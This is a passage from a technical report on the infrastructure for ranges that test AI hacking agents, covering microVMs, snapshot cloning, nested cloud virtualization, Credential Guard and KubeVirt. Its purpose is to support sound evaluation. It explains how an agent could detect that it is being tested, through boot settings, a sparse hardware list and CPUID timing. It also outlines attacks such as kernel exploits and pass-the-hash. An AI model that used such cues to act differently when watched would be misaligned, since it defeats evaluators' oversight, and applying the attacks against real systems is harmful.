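With QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor, Kata usually shares the container's files through virtio-fs, a virtual device that lets a guest use a host directory as if it were local. Firecracker has no such device, so Kata has to attach the files as a virtual disk. Otherwise, choosing a hypervisor mostly means trading features against size. The *FAQ* for Ignite, a related project, describes Firecracker as adding stronger isolation to Kata. Northflank uses Kata with Cloud Hypervisor for most of its work and Firecracker for some workloads.

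Kata's main advantage for a range is that it requires little rebuilding. Kubernetes lets an operator choose a runtime for each pod, so the images from a container range could run under Kata largely unchanged. The likely exceptions are images that need direct access to the server's network or devices. Kata uses more memory than Firecracker alone. PipeOps puts the figure at 160 MB or more per virtual machine, which would be about 25 GB for AgentCyberRange's 156 hosts.

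### What a separate kernel restores

Firecracker lets the builder supply a different kernel file for each host, so the example range's web server can have an old, unpatched kernel and its database a newer one. An agent that exploits a kernel bug on the web server becomes root there without gaining control of the server that runs the range.

Root also regains its usual powers on a Firecracker host, so the agent can change network settings, inspect the kernel's memory or try to hide its processes from the monitoring software. Under Kata, the agent becomes root inside a container, where root's powers are still limited by default. It would have to break out of the container to control the guest kernel, and would then be in Kata's minimal system rather than on a company's web server. Kata is therefore better at protecting the range from kernel exploits than at reproducing what an intruder gains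 from them.

Separate kernels also resolve Ghanem's objection about monitoring, at least for the Linux hosts. Each Firecracker guest has its own stream of kernel events, so a builder can install a company's monitoring software inside it as usual, provided the guest's kernel includes the features the software needs.

MicroVMs also confine a crash to one host, whereas a failed kernel exploit in a container range could take down every host and possibly several other trials.

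Firecracker limits how old the guest kernel can be. Its kernel policy lists Linux 5.10 and 6.1 as the guest versions the project tests, and warns that others may behave unexpectedly. When AWS announced Firecracker, it said that only relatively recent kernels would boot, and only with particular options switched on. Metasploitable 2, one of the practice targets in Nakata and Otsuka's experiment, has a 2.6 kernel from 2008. A builder could probably run its applications on a newer kernel in a microVM, but an attacker could then no longer attack the original kernel. The same applies to a company's forgotten server with Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, whose kernel is version 3.10.

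A kernel can have the right version number and still lack the expected bug. AWS publishes kernels for microVMs and often adds changes from later versions, so they can differ from the standard kernel with the same number. A builder who wants a particular vulnerability should test the exploit on the finished host before relying on that vulnerability in an attack path.

### What a microVM still leaves out

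A kernel built for microVMs may lack the code an exploit needs. Ordinary Linux distributions keep most drivers and many network protocols in modules. The kernel loads these modules when a program first needs them, which can expose old, little-used code to attackers. A 2017 bug in DCCP, a rarely used network protocol, let ordinary users become root on systems that loaded the protocol automatically.

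Firecracker's default boot settings turn off module loading, so the documentation for Crabbox, a tool that can run Firecracker, tells users to build any driver they need into the kernel itself. It also notes that an earlier version misspelled the setting, so Linux ignored it. If a vulnerable protocol is missing, a builder can change the default and compile a kernel with modules that includes it. Missing hardware is harder to replace. Bugs in graphics, USB or Wi-Fi drivers usually need a device that Firecracker doesn't emulate, although this matters more for laptops than for the servers in most ranges.

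A less obvious problem is that Firecracker doesn't support rebooting a guest. With the default settings on Intel and AMD processors, a reboot command ends the Firecracker process, and the guest disappears from the network. A kernel crash in the guest has the same result, because the default settings make Linux reboot one second later. A company's web server would normally come back after a failed exploit crashed it, and the intruder could try again. To reproduce that, or the deliberate restarts in AgentCyberRange, the builder needs a program outside the guest that detects when the process ends and starts a new one with the same disk.

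Kata also has the problem of missing services that Nakata and Otsuka had to correct by hand, because a container image doesn't boot like a computer even inside a virtual machine. A Firecracker disk can hold a complete Ubuntu installation that boots and starts its services normally. For an agent looking for badly configured background services, this difference may matter more than the separate kernel that both Firecracker and Kata provide.

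An agent can also tell fairly easily that it is on a microVM. Any user can normally read the kernel's boot settings, and Firecracker's defaults are distinctive. The hardware list is unusually short, and under Kata the list of mounted file systems may include virtio-fs. Virtualization alone is weak evidence of a test, because many real company servers are virtual machines. But few companies run a file server on a microVM, so signs of one are more suspicious.

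### Windows guests

Firecracker supports only Linux guests and OSv, a small operating system for running a single application in a virtual machine. Firecracker lacks the firmware and PC devices that a standard Windows installation needs.

Cloud Hypervisor has run Windows since version 0.10.0, according to its *Windows Support* document, which describes modern versions of Windows Server as compatible and reports successful tests of Windows Server 2019 and Windows Server Core 2004. The disk image must contain virtio drivers, which let Windows use devices designed for virtual machines, and the guest must boot through UEFI, the firmware of modern PCs. QEMU, which emulates a whole PC, has long run both server and desktop versions of Windows.

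Kata can't run Windows guests, even with Cloud Hypervisor, because its agent and the containers it creates need a Linux guest. A builder who wants a Windows domain controller on Cloud Hypervisor has to run it as a separate virtual machine outside Kata.

Moving Windows machines from QEMU to Cloud Hypervisor would gain little. The domain controller in Palmer and Chen's Ludus range has 4 GB of memory, and the move would save roughly 118 MB, or about 3%. Most of its start-up time is spent loading Windows itself. QEMU also has the better record with practice networks, since Ludus and similar tools build their Windows machines on it through Proxmox.

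### Many copies of one snapshot

Snapshots let evaluators start every trial from the same state. Suppose an evaluator starts the Linux hosts of the example range, waits until their applications are ready, saves each host and restores 50 copies of it for 50 trials. Differences between the results can't come from differences in installation. But the copies share clocks, random numbers and identities that would differ between real machines.

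Copies restored from the same snapshot share its memory until one of them changes part of it. The server then gives that copy its own version of that part. *Aquifer* (2026), which describes a system for sharing snapshots between servers, found that restored microVMs running serverless functions write to almost every part of memory they touch. Busy copies therefore soon need separate memory for most of what they use. A database that mostly answers read requests might share more, but an evaluator should measure this before planning to fit 50 copies on one server.

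**Clocks.** According to Firecracker's snapshot documentation, a restored guest's clock continues from the moment of the snapshot, so a machine restored after a week is a week behind. This can break a Windows domain, because Kerberos, its main login protocol, by default rejects requests when the two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes. In the example range, the file server would be unable to check logins with the domain controller, and valid credentials stolen by an agent could also fail. Log entries from different machines would be out of order too, making it hard to judge whether a defender could have followed the attack.

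The fix is simple, but the builder has to remember to apply it. Prisma, a database company that restores Firecracker machines after long idle periods, describes a setting that moves the guest's clock forward at restore. The guest can also synchronise with the server's clock or with a time server in the range. Setting the whole range to the same past date would work too, but the Windows machines would also need that date.

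Programs often start a random number generator once and draw from it for as long as they run. If the snapshot comes after the generator starts, every copy of the machine produces the same sequence. The usual fix is the Virtual Machine Generation ID, a number that the hypervisor changes whenever it restores or clones a machine, according to UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*. Linux then mixes the new number into its own random generator. According to Firecracker's guide to randomness in clones, Linux added this support in version 5.18. The standard 5.10 kernel therefore lacks it, as do the older kernels that a range builder might choose for their bugs.

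The problem extends beyond the kernel's generator, because the generators inside applications, and any identifiers they have already created, stay the same after cloning (Chalios, 2022, *#snapsafe*). Brooker and colleagues proposed letting a program mark its generator's memory so that Linux erases it before a snapshot, which forces the program to restart the generator. But deliberately vulnerable applications from ten years ago will not mark their memory this way. In *Working with snapshots*, AWS recommends creating secrets and identifiers only after each copy has started, and a range builder can do the same by restarting the affected programs in each copy.

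Whether repeated random numbers matter depends on what the agent can see. An agent in one trial can't normally use a session token from another, so identical tokens across 50 separate networks do no harm. They would do harm if the agent kept notes between trials or if a developer trained a model on the transcripts.

Simulated users are a more likely source of trouble. If the program that imitates employees started its random number generator before the machine was copied, an employee may mistype the file server's name at the same moment in every copy. The 50 trials would then test the agent against only one sequence of events, and the evaluator would underestimate how much the agent's success depends on luck. Identical sequences are useful for comparing two models, but to estimate how often one model would succeed, the evaluator should give each copy a different seed.

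**Identities.** Restoring the same host once in each of 50 isolated networks is mostly safe, but restoring one snapshot as several hosts in the same network causes address conflicts. *#SNAPSAFETY* (FOSDEM 2024), a set of slides from AWS, explains that the clones appear on the network with the same IP and hardware addresses. When two ports on a virtual switch use the same hardware address, the switch sends frames for that address to whichever port used it last, so connections to both hosts become unreliable.

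Clones also share passwords, machine identifiers and the private keys that identify a server for remote logins. An agent that took over the web server could use its key to impersonate the database, an attack path that nobody designed. Some real companies clone servers this carelessly, so a builder may want to include the weakness on purpose. Otherwise, the builder should give each host its own passwords, identifiers and keys before saving it.

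Firecracker doesn't guarantee that a guest's network connections survive a restore. If the web server had an open connection to the database at the time of the snapshot, the two hosts may have different records of its state after the restore. Most applications reconnect, but some only do so after an error. Domain membership can fail in a similar way, because a member machine and the domain controller share a password that the member changes periodically. If the file server's snapshot is older than the domain controller's, their passwords may no longer match. Saving all the hosts together and running one complete attack after a restore would prevent or reveal most of these faults.

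### The example range on microVMs

Four of the seven hosts in the example range can run on Firecracker.

| Host | Can it run on Firecracker? | What the builder has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Yes | The kernel must contain the intended bug |
| Database | Yes | It needs its own kernel and a working connection after restore |
| File server | Yes, with Samba | Its clock and domain password must match the domain controller's |
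| Monitoring sensor | Yes | It needs two network cards and copies of the traffic |
| Domain controller | No | Needs Windows |
| Workstation 1 | No | Needs Windows |
| Workstation 2 | No | Needs Windows |

The router between the subnets can be another microVM if it runs Linux. Firecracker allows several network cards per guest, but the kernel's boot settings can give an address to only one, so the guest has to configure the others itself. A commercial firewall that comes as a complete virtual machine will usually have to remain a full virtual machine. How the builder connects all these hosts determines whether the virtual switch passes broadcasts between them.

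The three Windows machines also limit how much memory microVMs can save across the range. They need 4 GB each, or 12 GB per copy of the range, while moving the four Linux hosts from QEMU to Firecracker saves about half a gigabyte. For this network, the reason to use microVMs would be to give separate kernels to hosts that would otherwise be containers. A builder who already runs every host as a full virtual machine has separate kernels and little reason to change.

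The case for microVMs is stronger for Linux container ranges such as AgentCyberRange and those from RangeFactory. Under Firecracker or Kata, these ranges could keep most of their applications and add kernel exploits to the attack paths without exposing the host server. Running Jiang and colleagues' end-to-end test attacks would be a good way to check which converted ranges still work.

An all-Linux version of the example range would lose its main target. The agent could still reach the file server, but it would find no Windows credentials to steal from memory, even if Samba replaced the domain controller. To keep that part of the attack, the builder has to run the three Windows hosts as full virtual machines on the same network as the microVMs.

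## The case for nested virtualization in rented cloud machines

MicroVMs and the full virtual machines that run Windows beside them need a hypervisor with access to the processor's virtualization features. AISI has that access on its large physical servers. An evaluator who rents an ordinary cloud machine may not have it, because the rented machine is already a virtual machine.

Nested virtualization gives the rented machine those features, so it can run a hypervisor of its own. AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* describes three layers. The first is a physical server with AWS's hypervisor, Nitro. The second is the outer guest, which Amazon calls an instance, and the third is the inner guests that run inside it. A whole range can fit in one instance, which the evaluator starts for a trial and deletes afterwards.

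### One disk request through two hypervisors

Intel and AMD processors have one mode for a hypervisor and another for guests, but none for a hypervisor that is itself a guest. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Janus* that software has to provide the missing support. Only the physical server's hypervisor runs in hypervisor mode. The outer guest's hypervisor runs in guest mode, and the physical server's hypervisor emulates the virtualization hardware for it.

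Each hypervisor describes its guests to the processor in a control structure, an area of memory that holds a guest's saved registers and lists the events that should interrupt it. The outer hypervisor writes one for every inner guest. The physical server's hypervisor combines it with its own settings into another control structure, which the processor uses instead.

Suppose the example range's web server is an inner guest and its kernel signals the virtual disk to request a read:

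1. The processor suspends the web server and switches to the physical server's hypervisor, the only one it recognises.
2. That hypervisor finds that the event belongs to the outer guest. It copies the details into the outer hypervisor's control structure and resumes the outer guest.
3. The outer hypervisor reads the details and passes the request to the program that imitates the disk.
4. The outer hypervisor executes the instruction that resumes a virtual machine. Guest mode doesn't permit this instruction, so the processor switches to the physical server's hypervisor again.
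5. The physical server's hypervisor updates the combined control structure and resumes the web server.

An ordinary virtual machine would need one switch to its hypervisor and one back. *Nested SEV* (Takiguchi and Kourai, 2026) describes the same arrangement on AMD processors, where the instruction and the control structure have different names.

Lai and colleagues timed the round trip by having an inner guest do nothing but call its hypervisor a million times. Each round trip took an average of 16,002 processor cycles, or about 5 microseconds at the processor's listed speed of 3.2 GHz. They attribute this time to keeping the two control structures consistent. The test machine's processor had a feature that let the outer hypervisor read and write its control structure directly. Without it, step 3 would cause further switches.

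The round trip delivers only the signal. The program that imitates the disk still has to read the web server's disk file through the outer guest's kernel. The outer guest's disk is also virtual, so its driver sends a second request, which the cloud provider's system carries out.

Memory has a similar problem. A processor can translate a guest's memory addresses in two stages, but an inner guest needs three: from the program's address to the inner guest's memory, then to the outer guest's memory, then to the physical server's. The physical server's hypervisor merges the last two stages into one table and fills it in as the inner guest first uses each part of memory. Filling in a missing entry took about 56,000 cycles, or 17 microseconds, on Lai and colleagues' system, because both hypervisors had to update their tables. At that rate, the delays would total about 18 seconds for a 4 GB Windows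 machine that used all its memory in 4 KB pieces, though larger pieces would greatly reduce the total.

Later accesses to the same memory avoid this work. In one test, writing to 8 GB of memory that was already in the table took 2.38 seconds in an inner guest and 2.29 seconds in an outer guest. An evaluator can therefore avoid most of the delay by starting the range's applications before the trial.

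### Measured costs

Oracle compared Firecracker on one of its rented virtual machines with Firecracker on a physical server with a processor from the same family. It used the same Firecracker version, guest kernel and disk image on both. Each test ran five times in a single microVM with one virtual processor and 5 GB of memory.

| Test | Inside a rented virtual machine | On a physical server | Nested result as a share of physical |
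|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, events per second | 1,607 | 1,663 | 97% |
| Memory writes, MiB per second | 29,808 | 32,305 | 92% |
| Memory reads, MiB per second | 50,261 | 55,765 | 90% |
| Sequential disk writes, MiB per second | 647 | 749 | 86% |
| Random disk reads, MiB per second | 144 | 257 | 56% |
| Random disk writes, MiB per second | 96 | 171 | 56% |

The processor result is good because ordinary calculations run directly on the hardware and rarely involve either hypervisor. Random disk access loses more speed because it involves many small requests, each of which must pass through both layers. But Oracle's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nesting. Even without inner guests, a rented virtual machine would have somewhat slower disk access than a physical server, and the two machines may have used different storage. Oracle describes the results as illustrative figures from one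 environment.

Oracle didn't test network traffic. The closest measurements come from Lai and colleagues, who tested two in-memory databases, Redis and Memcached. The databases ran in an inner guest and received requests from programs in the outer guest, so every request crossed the virtual network between them. Janus, the researchers' own form of nesting, handled 45% more Redis requests and 48% more Memcached requests than standard nesting with KVM. Standard nesting therefore had about a third less throughput than Janus on the same hardware, though some of that gap came from memory handling rather than the network.

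Workloads that keep starting new processes also did badly under standard nesting. With eight virtual processors, Janus ran four such tests, including compiling a Linux kernel, 52% faster on average. Lai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which memory-intensive programs ran up to about 100 times slower. Most of the team work for Alibaba Cloud or Ant Group, which run Janus in production, so they had a reason to choose tests that expose the weaknesses of standard nesting. But they did switch on several optimisations for standard nesting.

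Customers can't install Janus themselves because it changes the physical server's hypervisor, but cloud providers could adopt it or something similar. In *Accelerating Nested Virtualization with HyperTurtle*, Ben Zur, Krebs and colleagues (2025) moved part of the outer hypervisor's work into the physical server's hypervisor. This made the missing-memory step five times faster and sped up the booting of Kata containers by as much as 27%.

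This overhead should rarely change the result of an AI agent's trial. A 5-microsecond delay matters little to an agent that waits several seconds for its model to choose the next command, and the agent's network scans use far less capacity than a database benchmark. The disk is most likely to cause trouble, especially when three Windows machines boot at once or a monitoring server indexes a large volume of events.

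### Timing an attacker can notice

Programs use the CPUID instruction to check which features the processor has. On a physical machine, it typically takes a few hundred cycles at most. In an inner guest, it triggers the full round trip through both hypervisors, so a short program can detect the difference. *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) argues that this can't be fixed completely because every layer must add some overhead. Otherwise, one machine could run an endless stack of layers.

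Slow timing, like other signs of virtualization, is weak evidence of a test. It could matter more to an exploit that depends on a race, where the attacker has to change something in the brief interval after the kernel checks it and before the kernel uses it. An extra switch at the wrong moment could lengthen that interval or make the attacker miss it. Attacks that infer secrets from small differences in memory timing would probably work less well too. An evaluator who includes either kind of attack should test it on the nested range, and should not treat its success rate there as an estimate for a physical server.

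A less predictable delay can occur if the cloud provider moves the outer guest to another physical server during a trial. The provider has to track which parts of the guest's memory change while it copies them. With standard nesting, the first write to each piece of memory then causes another switch. In Lai and colleagues' test, tracking increased the time for the 8 GB write in an inner guest from 2.38 to 6.49 seconds. The range would slow down during the move, and its own logs would not show why.

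### Which rented machines allow nesting

Until February 2026, AWS customers who wanted to run their own virtual machines had to rent bare-metal instances, which are whole physical servers. Two Six Technologies' *Running Thousands of KVM Guests on Amazon's New i3.metal Instances* shows that these servers could hold many virtual machines, but they were expensive for a small range. According to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances*, many developers rented Amazon's Mac instances only because they were the cheapest bare-metal option.

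AWS added the new option on 12 February 2026, as Akaike (2026) reported in *I tried nested virtualization which is now available*. At first it covered three instance families, C8i, M8i and R8i. AWS now lists 18:

| Type | Families that allow nesting |
|---|---|
| General purpose | M7i, M7i-flex, M8i, M8id, M8i-flex |
| More processing power | C7i, C7i-flex, C8i, C8id, C8i-flex |
| More memory | R7i, R7iz, R8i, R8id, R8i-flex, X8i |
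| More local storage | I7i, I7ie |

The AWS instances that support nested virtualization all have Intel processors. Nesting costs nothing extra, and a customer can switch it on at launch or later, while the instance is stopped. AWS supports two hypervisors in the outer guest, KVM and Microsoft's Hyper-V. Ludus runs on Proxmox, which uses KVM, so a builder could probably run it and its Windows practice networks in an instance, though the network settings would likely need some work. AWS still advises customers with demanding workloads or strict latency limits to consider bare metal.

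Techzine's *AWS expands EC2 with support for nested virtualization* points out that the list of supported hypervisors omits VMware's ESXi, which is widespread in companies. This matters if the range should include an ESXi server as a target. ESXi would run as an inner guest, and the machines it hosted would form a fourth layer.

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offered nesting years before AWS. On Google Cloud, the customer has to enable it for each machine, and not every machine series supports it. On Azure, support depends on the machine's size. It began with the Dv3 and Ev3 series, according to Microsoft Azure's *Nested Virtualization in Azure*. Choosing a suitable size isn't always easy. In *Create Azure burstable VM with nested virtualization*, Häussermann (2025) asked how to make sure a new machine would support nesting, even though an existing one already had Hyper-V enabled. On a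 Linux outer guest, the quickest way to check for nesting support is to see whether /dev/kvm exists. Oracle gives the same test for its cloud, where only some machine types support nesting.

PVM, a modified version of KVM, can also run inner guests without the provider's permission, because it handles them entirely in software within the outer guest. Ellis, who sells a product that includes PVM, writes in *How to run Firecracker without KVM on cloud VMs* that it works on any cloud machine with a 64-bit x86 processor. In Lai and colleagues' test, a switch between an inner guest and its hypervisor took 2,681 cycles with PVM, a sixth as many as with standard nesting. But PVM requires a modified guest kernel, which rules out Windows, and runs that kernel at the privilege level normally used for ordinary programs. It is therefore a poor choice for a range where kernel exploits need to behave as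 they would on a company's server.

A provider can also withdraw nesting. VEXXHOST's *Detecting Nested Virtualization Usage on KVM Hosts After CVE-2026-53359* describes a tool for cloud operators who are deciding whether to disable nesting because of a flaw in KVM. The tool detects whether anyone is using it. A range that depends on one provider's support for nesting could stop working between two rounds of tests.

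Evaluators who want to hide a range from the cloud provider have fewer options. Some providers offer encrypted virtual machines whose memory the provider's staff can't read. Takiguchi and Kourai found that existing systems either left the outer guest unencrypted or allowed only one inner guest. Their system, a research prototype, encrypts the outer guest and several inner ones, with an average overhead of 0.9% to 30% depending on the configuration.

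### A range in one disposable instance

Engineers wanted nested virtualization for test networks long before they used those networks to test AI attackers. Red Hat's early description of nesting with KVM uses the example of OpenStack, a system for running private clouds that needs several servers and a complicated network between them. With nesting, engineers could put the whole setup inside one virtual machine, then save it before an upgrade or give a copy to everyone on a training course.

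An AI evaluation has much the same needs. An evaluator can build the range once, shut down the inner guests, and save the instance's disk as an image. The image captures all the hosts at the same moment, so the file server's domain password still matches the domain controller's. To run 50 trials, the evaluator starts 50 instances from that image. Each trial gets its own copy of the network, and one agent's password cracking can't slow another agent's range. When a trial ends, the evaluator deletes the instance, along with any back doors the agent left in it.

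A saved disk doesn't normally include the outer guest's memory, so the inner guests have to boot in each new instance. The builder can avoid this by saving the inner guests' memory to files on the disk and restoring them from those files. Every host then needs the same precautions about clocks and random numbers as any restored microVM.

Inner guests can also run systems that the cloud provider wouldn't start directly. An old operating system may have no drivers for a modern instance's disk and network card, but QEMU can emulate hardware it recognises in an inner guest. The range can therefore include a forgotten server with a 2008 kernel, which Firecracker can't run, as well as a desktop version of Windows.

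The evaluator also controls the network between the inner guests. Their traffic stays on a virtual switch inside the instance, where broadcasts can reach every host on a segment and a sensor can receive copies of the frames. The evaluator can block everything except the agent's commands at a single point, the instance's connection to the outside. The agent must not reach the provider's metadata service, an internal address from which an instance can fetch passwords for the cloud account. An inner guest can often reach this service through the outer guest's connection, which would give the agent an attack path that the range's designer didn't plan.

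Rented virtual machines are also quicker to obtain than physical ones. Lai and colleagues note that bare-metal instances start slowly, so companies keep spare ones running for busy periods. Evaluators have busy periods too, often just before a model's release. Michael Boulos, a Google engineer quoted by InfoQ, argues that customers will sometimes give up peak performance to manage all their machines the same way. Anurag Goel, founder of the cloud company Render, welcomed AWS's change because it let customers run Firecracker without paying for bare metal.

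AWS now offers a simpler option for Linux hosts. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that one setting gives each Kubernetes pod its own Firecracker microVM at no extra charge, with at most five per virtual processor. A container range such as AgentCyberRange could get separate kernels this way without the evaluator managing a hypervisor. A range with Windows machines would still need another solution.

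### A budget for the example range

The example range fits in a modest instance. The budget below gives each Windows machine 4 GB and two virtual processors, as Palmer and Chen did for their domain controller. The Linux figures are estimates for lightly used servers, with more for the sensor because it inspects all the traffic. The outer guest needs about 2 GB for its Linux system and another 1 GB for eight QEMU processes.

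| Component | Memory | Virtual processors |
|---|---|---|
| Outer guest and QEMU | 3 GB | Shared |
| Web server | 2 GB | 1 |
| Database | 2 GB | 1 |
| File server | 2 GB | 1 |
| Router and firewall | 1 GB | 1 |
| Monitoring sensor | 4 GB | 2 |
| Domain controller | 4 GB | 2 |
| Workstation 1 | 4 GB | 2 |
| Workstation 2 | 4 GB | 2 |
| **Total** | **26 GB** | **12** |

VPSBenchmarks' *Amazon AWS* (2026) lists an m8i.xlarge instance with four processors and 15 GB of memory. The next size up, m8i.2xlarge, has twice as much of each, so the range fits with about 4 GB of memory to spare. Adding two servers for endpoint monitoring, as Palk did in his lab, would require the next size above m8i.2xlarge.

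The inner guests have 12 virtual processors between them, and the instance has eight. This usually works because most of the hosts are idle most of the time. But if the agent starts cracking passwords on the web server, the domain controller may respond more slowly, which wouldn't happen if they were separate computers. The builder can prevent this by limiting each host's share of the processors. The instance's eight processors are also normally four physical cores running two threads each, so at full load they do less work than eight physical cores would.

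A single instance can hold much larger ranges. AWS's largest M8i instance, the 96xlarge, at the same ratio has 384 processors and roughly 1,500 GB of memory, enough for about 360 hosts with 4 GB each. All of AgentCyberRange would take less than a quarter of that memory if run as full virtual machines with 2 GB each, and AISI's The Last Ones would need about 80 GB at 4 GB per host.

One machine usually has enough capacity for the ranges that evaluators have published. It would not have enough for a copy of a company with thousands of computers, or for a range in which every host runs heavy software. The builder would then have to spread the range over several instances and connect their virtual switches through the provider's network. Using a single instance also means that if the outer guest crashes, the evaluator loses the targets and the sensor's records at once. Sending the records to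 storage outside the instance during the trial protects them from such a crash.

### Windows instances and Credential Guard

When nested virtualization is enabled on a Windows instance, AWS automatically disables Virtual Secure Mode. This stops Credential Guard from working and could change which attacks succeed.

Virtual Secure Mode uses the processor's virtualization features to set aside memory that even the Windows kernel can't read. Credential Guard stores the login secrets of domain users there. These include password hashes for NTLM, an older Windows login protocol, and the main Kerberos ticket a user receives at login. Without Credential Guard, Windows keeps these secrets in the memory of its login process, where an intruder with administrator rights can copy them.

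An attacker often doesn't need to crack a stolen hash, because NTLM accepts proof of having the hash as a login. Using the hash to log in to other machines is called pass-the-hash, and a similar attack with a stolen Kerberos ticket is called pass-the-ticket. Suppose a domain administrator has logged in to Workstation 1 and the agent then gains SYSTEM there. Without Credential Guard, the agent can copy the administrator's hash and use it to take over the domain controller. With Credential Guard, it has to find another way, such as recording the administrator's password the next time it is typed. The agent could still steal the passwords of a machine's local accounts or the account database on the domain controller, which Credential Guard doesn't protect.

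AWS's warning applies to "a Windows instance", meaning a rented machine that runs Windows. AWS re:Post's *Nested virtualization on virtual Amazon EC2 instances* shows a Windows Server instance running Hyper-V and developers' tools. A builder who joined such an instance to the range's domain would add a host with weaker protection than the same Windows installation might have elsewhere. The simplest way to avoid this is to run Linux and KVM on the rented machine and keep that machine out of the range.

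The Windows workstations would then be inner guests, which the warning doesn't mention, but Credential Guard might still not work on them. Under KVM, Windows has to start a small hypervisor of its own to create Virtual Secure Mode, so KVM must pass the virtualization features on to the inner guest. That hypervisor adds a fourth layer, and AWS describes only three. If the outer guest runs Windows with Hyper-V, AWS doesn't specify whether the inner guests lose Virtual Secure Mode too.

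A builder can open the System Information program on each finished workstation to see whether Credential Guard is running. This check is easy to forget because recent business versions of Windows turn the feature on by default when the hardware allows it and otherwise start without it. A range without Credential Guard still represents the many companies that have older machines or never enabled it. But if an agent takes over the domain there with a stolen hash, that doesn't show it could do the same at a company where the feature is on.

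## The case for mixed ranges: containerized services beside Windows machines

Only three of the seven hosts in the example range need Windows. A range made entirely of full virtual machines still runs a separate operating system for each of the seven, while one made entirely of containers has no real Windows domain to attack. Advocates of mixed ranges would use full virtual machines for the hosts whose operating system matters to the attack and containers for the rest.

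Other practice networks have a similar balance. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested their agents in networks including Dante, where five of the 15 machines run Windows. Most hosts may not need to be attackable, since 113 of the 156 in AgentCyberRange are decoys or supporting services. A container can serve as a decoy because a decoy only has to respond plausibly to scans and login attempts.

In *A novel autonomous container-based platform for cybersecurity training and research*, Chouliaras and colleagues (2023) measured how much containers save on a university training range. They started up to ten small virtual machines, each with 512 MB of memory, and then up to ten containers.

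| Number started | Memory, virtual machines | Memory, containers | Start time, virtual machines | Start time, containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 MB | 40 MB | 17 s | 9 s |
| 4 | 1,953 MB | 78 MB | 41 s | 16 s |
| 10 | 6,269 MB | 93 MB | 77 s | 16 s |

The growth for virtual machines is close to proportional between four machines and ten, although Chouliaras and colleagues call it exponential. Ten containers that use 93 MB in total can't be doing much work, so these figures apply better to decoys than to busy databases.

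Builders also have plenty of vulnerable containers to choose from. The 239 applications that Jiang and colleagues attacked successfully cover 122 products, with vulnerabilities disclosed between 2010 and 2026. A builder could link the containers to the Windows machines by storing a domain user's password in an application that lets an attacker read stored passwords. The builder should still rerun the whole attack after adding the Windows machines, because a firewall, for example, may block an exploit's connection back to the attacker.

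### A Linux virtual machine full of containers

The simplest design adds one Linux virtual machine to a Windows range, such as one built with Ludus. This machine runs Docker, and its network card connects to the same virtual switch as the Windows machines. The builder attaches the containers to that card so that each has its own address on the office subnet. With Docker's default settings, the containers would instead share the Linux machine's address, and an agent's scan would show one computer with many services.

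Gurramkonda and colleagues recommend running containers inside hardened virtual machines as a practical balance for cloud systems. This suits a range too, because an agent that exploits the kernel from a container takes over the Linux virtual machine and every other container on it, but not the physical server. If that virtual machine connects to both subnets, the agent can bypass the firewall. Using a separate Linux virtual machine for each subnet prevents this.

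Chouliaras and colleagues built their range on OpenStack, a private-cloud system whose Kuryr component can attach containers directly to the same networks as virtual machines and physical servers. But the two attack scenarios in their article use only containers, so they don't show a mixed exercise working.

### Virtual machines inside Kubernetes pods

KubeVirt is an open-source addition to Kubernetes that runs virtual machines alongside containers. Red Hat's *What is KubeVirt?* describes it as a pod with a KVM virtual machine inside. KubeVirt suits evaluators who already run containers on Kubernetes. The project is active and released version 1.9 in July 2026.

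The builder writes a text file describing the virtual machine, including its memory, disks and networks. A KubeVirt controller creates a pod for the machine, and Kubernetes chooses a server to run the pod. Inside the pod, a program called virt-launcher starts QEMU through libvirt, a standard tool for managing virtual machines. According to StarlingX's *KubeVirt Architecture*, each of these pods has its own copy of libvirt. Red Hat's version of KubeVirt runs libvirt under an ordinary account. An agent that broke out of QEMU would therefore be in a pod with few privileges, but it could then attack the server's kernel.

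AWS re:Post's *Run Virtual Machine workloads with KubeVirt on Amazon EKS Hybrid Nodes* shows how to install Windows Server 2022 this way. The builder uploads the installation disc to the cluster and creates a machine with two processor cores, 4 GB of memory and an 80 GB disk. It has UEFI firmware, a SATA disk and an emulated Intel e1000 network card, so Windows needs no special drivers. The guide recommends physical servers for production. Servers that are themselves virtual machines need nested virtualization.

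By default, a pod connects to a network shared by the whole cluster. KubeVirt's *Interfaces and Networks* describes two ways to connect a virtual machine to it. In masquerade mode, the machine has a private address hidden behind the pod's address, while in bridge mode it takes over the pod's address. The Multus plugin can connect the machine to further networks, such as a Linux bridge. According to Red Hat's *Creating a Linux Bridge Secondary Network for Virtual Machines*, that bridge acts as a layer-2 switch between pods and virtual machines on the same server.

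A range needs one such bridge for each subnet. The builder can leave the virtual machines off the cluster's default network, but ordinary pods normally stay connected to it. Unless the builder adds rules to block traffic over the default network, an agent on the web server could use it to reach the file server without passing through the firewall.

CNCF's *Announcing the release of KubeVirt v1.8* (2026) reports that an operator can now move a virtual machine to another network without restarting it. A defender could therefore quarantine a workstation during a trial while the agent's programs are still running on it.

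### Windows inside a container image

A builder can also run QEMU inside a container to boot a Windows disk. Docker manages this container like any other, so one configuration file can start the Windows machines and the Linux services together. The container needs access to /dev/kvm, or Windows will run very slowly.

*pokiSEC* (2025) describes such a system for examining malware. The user uploads a Windows disk, works with the machine through a web browser and discards it afterwards. *OS-Wizard* (2026) describes the same arrangement with a Linux desktop, for training AI agents to use software. Each machine has four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory.

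This method makes Windows easier to start but doesn't reduce the resources it needs. It also complicates the network, because Docker assigns its address to the container rather than to Windows. The builder has to bridge the two or forward every port an attacker might use.

All three designs normally use QEMU for the Windows machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) also reports using QEMU for a network of VMs, and gives Windows support as one reason for rejecting smaller virtual machine monitors.

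### A mixed range for under 700 euros

In *Clustering hybrid cyber ranges for cybersecurity education purposes*, De Salle (2023) used KubeVirt to build a teaching range from four small Intel computers, a Raspberry Pi and a router. The parts cost about 680 euros, with the Intel computers priced second-hand, and the range drew at most 35 watts.

In the main exercise, a student logs in to an employee's Raspberry Pi and finds a password for a file server. The file server holds a key to a third machine, which stores a software licence. De Salle built one version entirely from containers and another that used a virtual machine for the Raspberry Pi, then started each version 20 times. The average start time was 12.2 seconds for the container version and 81.9 seconds for the mixed version.

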